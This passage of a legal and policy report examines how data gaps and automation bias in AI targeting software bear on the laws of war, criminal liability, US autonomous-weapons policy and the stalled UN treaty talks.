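Neither article specifies how much doubt is enough. If the slightest doubt counted, attackers could hardly ever fire. When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that Article 50 applies only if substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the information reasonably available. Since July 2023 the Pentagon's law of war manual has told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military.

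When a soldier cannot tell whether a distant figure is a fighter or a civilian, the law requires the soldier to assume the figure is a civilian. An image classifier has no such default and assigns the figure to whichever category fits best. Designers can require a higher score for "military" than for "civilian", which brings the software closer to the legal rule, but the combine harvester that scored 95% would still pass most thresholds.

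### Doubt that the display conceals

The operator who sees "military truck, 91%" may feel no doubt. If "doubt" in the protocol means a feeling of uncertainty, the lorry driver then loses the legal protection that the operator's doubt would have provided. Under that reading, civilians would have the least protection when displays were most misleading.

Trial judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal applied a more demanding test in the 2003 case against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić. They held that soldiers must not attack a person unless they can reasonably believe, from the information available to them, that the person is a combatant. An operator who ignored a child climbing down from the cab would fail this test, but one who saw only a tarpaulin and a label from well-tested software might pass it, even though the label was worthless.

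The answer changes if someone else in the armed force knew about the data gap. Suppose test engineers had found that the software labels 95% of covered vehicles as military, and their report reached the planners but not the operator. The operator's belief would still be reasonable, but the planners would have grounds for doubt. Article 57 applies to people who plan an attack as well as those who decide on it, so the planners would have to act on the report, for example by keeping the weapon away from roads where farmers cover their loads.

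If nobody knows that data is missing, nobody has a specific reason to doubt the label, so the rule on doubt does not help. The duty to verify still applies, because attackers must do everything feasible to check a target even when it looks certain. This makes verification the more useful rule for hidden data gaps.

Operators' legal duties also depend on what they know about data gaps in general. In the earlier calculation, an operator who trusted the test results should have been 89% sure that the vehicle was military, and one who allowed a 20% chance of a gap should have been 64% sure. Lawyers could argue about whether 64% leaves substantial doubt, but the doubt is much harder to dismiss than at 89%. Teaching operators how often their software meets untested conditions could therefore create a legal duty to hold fire where they would previously have seen no reason to.

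### When a misled operator is guilty of a war crime

An operator can fail in one of these duties without committing a crime. *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility* (Coco, *Journal of International Criminal Justice*, 2023) examines when a mistake caused by over-trust becomes a war crime. In its main example, a patrolling drone misidentifies a civilian car as an enemy military vehicle. The operator either authorises the attack or, in the on-the-loop version, decides not to stop it.

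The Statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) generally requires intent and knowledge. To be guilty of attacking civilians, the operator must have known that the people in the car were civilians and meant to attack them. An operator who relied on the machine and wrongly believed they were not civilians lacked this knowledge, so the mistake is a defence. The belief must be honest but need not be reasonable, although judges may infer from a very unreasonable belief that the operator did not really hold it.

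Coco considers two ways round this obstacle and finds both uncertain. The legal scholar Tim McFarland has proposed that "knowledge" should include wilful blindness, in which someone realises that a fact is very probable but avoids confirming it so as to deny knowing it. No ICC judgment had adopted this reading, and even a wilfully blind operator might lack the intent to attack civilians. The second way is to charge the operator with a different crime, launching an attack that causes clearly excessive civilian harm. But a footnote to the court's official definition of that crime requires the attacker to have judged the harm excessive, which an operator whose screen showed no civilians would not have done.

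Other legal systems set lower standards. The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness, which means foreseeing that a harmful result is possible and accepting the risk. National laws can go further and punish negligence, which means taking an unjustifiable risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. The table applies these standards to the farm lorry.

| What the operator thought | Intent and knowledge | Recklessness | Negligence |
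|---|---|---|---|
| Knew that the driver was a civilian | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| Thought the label might well be wrong, but approved | Probably not guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| Never considered an error, though the video showed farm workers loading hay | Not guilty | Not guilty | Probably guilty |
| Saw no sign of an error, and there was none to see | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |

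The operator in the third row is the clearest case of automation bias and can be convicted only under a negligence standard. Under the other two standards, automation bias helps the defence, because an operator who trusts the machine completely is harder to convict than one who has misgivings. Warning operators about a particular data gap makes them more likely to catch the error, but also easier to convict if they ignore the warning.

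Coco suggests that lawmakers consider making negligence enough to convict someone of a crime committed with autonomous weapons, or dropping the mental requirement altogether, with lighter sentences than for deliberate crimes. Coco also mentions legal scholar Jens Ohlin's proposal for a new offence of recklessly perpetrating an international crime. A negligence standard would fit the evidence on automation bias fairly well, since it separates operators who overlooked something visible from those who had nothing to see. Without any mental requirement, courts would also convict the operator in the last row, who could have avoided the crime only by refusing targets that looked sound.

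The threat of punishment may not make operators more careful. Coco cites early research in which accountability reduced automation bias, but acknowledges that others dispute this conclusion. The experiments that Romeo and Conti reviewed do not support it either. Coco also proposes that operators give a full explanation whenever they approve a machine's target or decline to veto it. This might slow hasty approvals, but refusals should then require an explanation too.

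### Commanders, developers and the state

A commander can be criminally responsible for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. Coco explains that, on the orthodox view, those subordinates must be humans who committed a crime. On that view, a weapon does not count as a subordinate, and an operator who honestly believed a false label may not have committed a crime, so the commander may not be responsible either. Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias have argued that a "crime" here could mean any forbidden act, whoever or whatever carried it out. According to Coco, neither courts nor states had adopted this view.

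Commanders can also be guilty because of their own decisions. Suppose a commander approves a list of targets knowing that about one name in ten is wrong, and gives reviewers 20 seconds to check each name. Under a recklessness standard, prosecutors would have a stronger case against the commander than against the reviewers, because the commander knew the error rate and set the pace.

Developers are harder to prosecute. Coco gives the example of someone who deliberately programs unlawful targeting criteria into a weapon, but few data gaps are deliberate. The people who assembled the training images may have done so years before the war, without knowing where the weapon would be used. The case is stronger against a developer who found a dangerous data gap during testing and hid it from the armed forces.

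A state can be responsible for a violation even if no one is convicted. Under Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for everything its armed forces do and may have to pay compensation for violations. The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy shows how this can work when the data are wrong. The committee that reviewed NATO's campaign thought it wrong to blame the aircrew, who had received the wrong target, or senior leaders, who had received wrong information from another agency. The United States paid China $28 million for damage to the building and paid $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead.

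State responsibility suits mistakes that many people contributed to, such as an outdated record that several reviewers missed. But lawyers disagree about whether a state breaks the law when its forces make an honest and reasonable mistake about a target. If it does not, a data gap that was hard to notice could excuse the state as well as the operator. The state also pays compensation from the national budget, so the officials who let the record go out of date may bear none of the cost.

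### American policy

The main American rules are in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. A U.S. Department of Defense summary lists its central requirements: designers must leave people room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force, operators must act with appropriate care and obey the law of war, and weapons must have proved reliable under realistic conditions. The directive also requires controls that trained operators can readily understand, with feedback on the system's status. This last requirement does little about data gaps, because a system can lack data while everything a status display would cover is working normally.

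Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty, complained that the directive lets officials waive the senior reviews it requires before autonomous weapons are developed and fielded, and that key terms remain ambiguous. The most important is "appropriate levels of human judgment". An operator who approved the farm lorry after ten seconds did exercise judgement, but the phrase does not establish whether it was enough.

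The directive's scope is a bigger problem for the misled operator. It covers weapon systems, including semi-autonomous weapons that point out possible targets to their operators. It does not count separate software such as Maven, which recommends targets that a crewed aircraft might then bomb, as a weapon. The evidence from Minab and Gaza concerns this kind of software. CSIS proposes a new definition that would treat the whole kill chain, the steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. This would bring the software's data and displays under the same testing rules as the weapon, but it could also subject every database that feeds a target list to weapons reviews. Just Security argues for updating the existing definitions rather than overhauling them.

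The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by early September. No new version appears to have come out since. The memorandum criticizes "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations and calls for faster adoption of AI, but it also requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines reliability as performing as required "under given conditions", and robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including "outside intended operating conditions". By these definitions, software that is right about uncovered trucks and wrong about covered ones can be reliable without being robust. An updated directive that required testing for both would do more to address data gaps than the phrase "human judgment" has.

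Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary a week after the memorandum, warning that a rapid rewrite could endanger American troops and allies (Gallego, 2026). He asked what would protect them if the new version sped up deployment, shortened testing or limited operators' ability to exercise judgement.

Congress may put some of these rules into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee completed in June. The bill, which covers military AI as well as autonomous weapons, would require systems to let operators supervise and stop them, give operators adequate monitoring data, and record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. These records could give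 researchers data they now lack on how often operators approve wrong targets and what those operators saw at the time.

The bill also has weaknesses. It would require the Pentagon's operational testing office to make sure that systems work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt, but the year's budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the bill would forbid using AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgement, but does not specify what that judgement would involve. The bill would therefore extend the directive's central phrase to decision support without making it much clearer.

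### International declarations and the UN talks

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, addresses automation bias by name. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but Russia and China have not. It covers military AI in general, including decision support. Governments that endorse it agree to train the people who use or approve such systems to understand the systems' capabilities and limits, so that they can make informed judgements and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". They also agree to test the systems rigorously and to provide safeguards, such as the ability to switch a system off.

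The declaration is not legally binding and has no inspectors. It relies on training to deal with automation bias, but the testing it promises is more relevant to data gaps that nobody knows about.

Negotiations on binding rules have taken place mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. An expert group spent three years on a draft text. In its 18 December version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. A rule with this scope would probably cover a drone that can attack unaided, even while it is set to wait for approval, but would not cover software that only proposes targets.

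Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) reports that delegates were still debating the meaning of the draft's main phrase for the human role, "context-appropriate human judgment and control", in September 2025, when 42 states jointly called for negotiations based on the text. The wording varies even among allies. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the United States refers to appropriate levels of human judgement, Britain to "appropriate human oversight" and NATO to "appropriate levels of judgment and care". None of these phrases specifies what information the person must have.

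Delegates came closer to the problem of data gaps when they discussed testing. In the group's final session in September 2026, according to United Nations transcripts, Mexico argued for realistic simulations because systems have cognitive limitations and their algorithms may be biased. Such simulations would help find gaps in the data before the weapon reaches an operator. The group adopted its report, but Turkey agreed only on the understanding that the report's list of elements created no new legal obligations.

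The convention's Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the talks from the side that wanted a treaty. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. The convention works by consensus, so any state can block a decision. Over several days, "protocol" became "instrument", and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions was removed. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". At about 3:30 a.m. on the last day, the text changed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", leaving the instrument's content and legal status unsettled. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to Russian and American opposition.

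### A binding treaty or national rules

Supporters of a treaty say that the weapons are spreading faster than diplomacy is progressing. Nicole van Rooijen, who directs the campaign Stop Killer Robots, said after the conference that armies were already using the technology, including AI in targeting, and that delay "puts civilians and humanity at risk". In *Box V* (2026), its March statement to the expert group, the campaign had welcomed the draft's recognition that responsibility cannot pass to machines. The International Committee of the Red Cross has called since 2021 for bans on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and on those that target people. The first ban bears directly on missing data, because anyone who wanted to use a weapon would have to show beforehand that its behaviour was predictable in the conditions it would meet.

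The governments that resist a treaty say that humanitarian law already applies to these weapons, and that each state should implement it through its own reviews, testing and training. The American memorandum argues that AI can "enable precise operations that minimize harm to civilians", and that rivals are developing autonomous weapons with little regard for human oversight. On this view, binding limits would slow the armed forces that take the law seriously without affecting the others. National rules are also quicker to change. The memorandum orders a yearly review of Directive 3000.09, whereas the expert group needed three years to produce a text that the Review Conference then declined to negotiate.

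Much of this disagreement is about whether the duty to do "everything feasible" is specific enough. The duty already forbids an attack on an unverified target when a check was possible. But each armed force decides what was possible, and a force that buys no second sensor and hires few analysts will find that few checks were possible. A treaty or a national rule could set a minimum, such as testing in the conditions of use or an independent source for certain targets. A national rule could also cover decision support, which the draft UN text does not, but the government could waive it in the middle of a war, when operators have the most targets and the least time.

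Løvold concludes that states wanting binding rules will now have to seek them outside the convention. Governments did this for anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions, agreeing the bans in separate talks where no single state had a veto. The United States, Russia and China have not joined either treaty.
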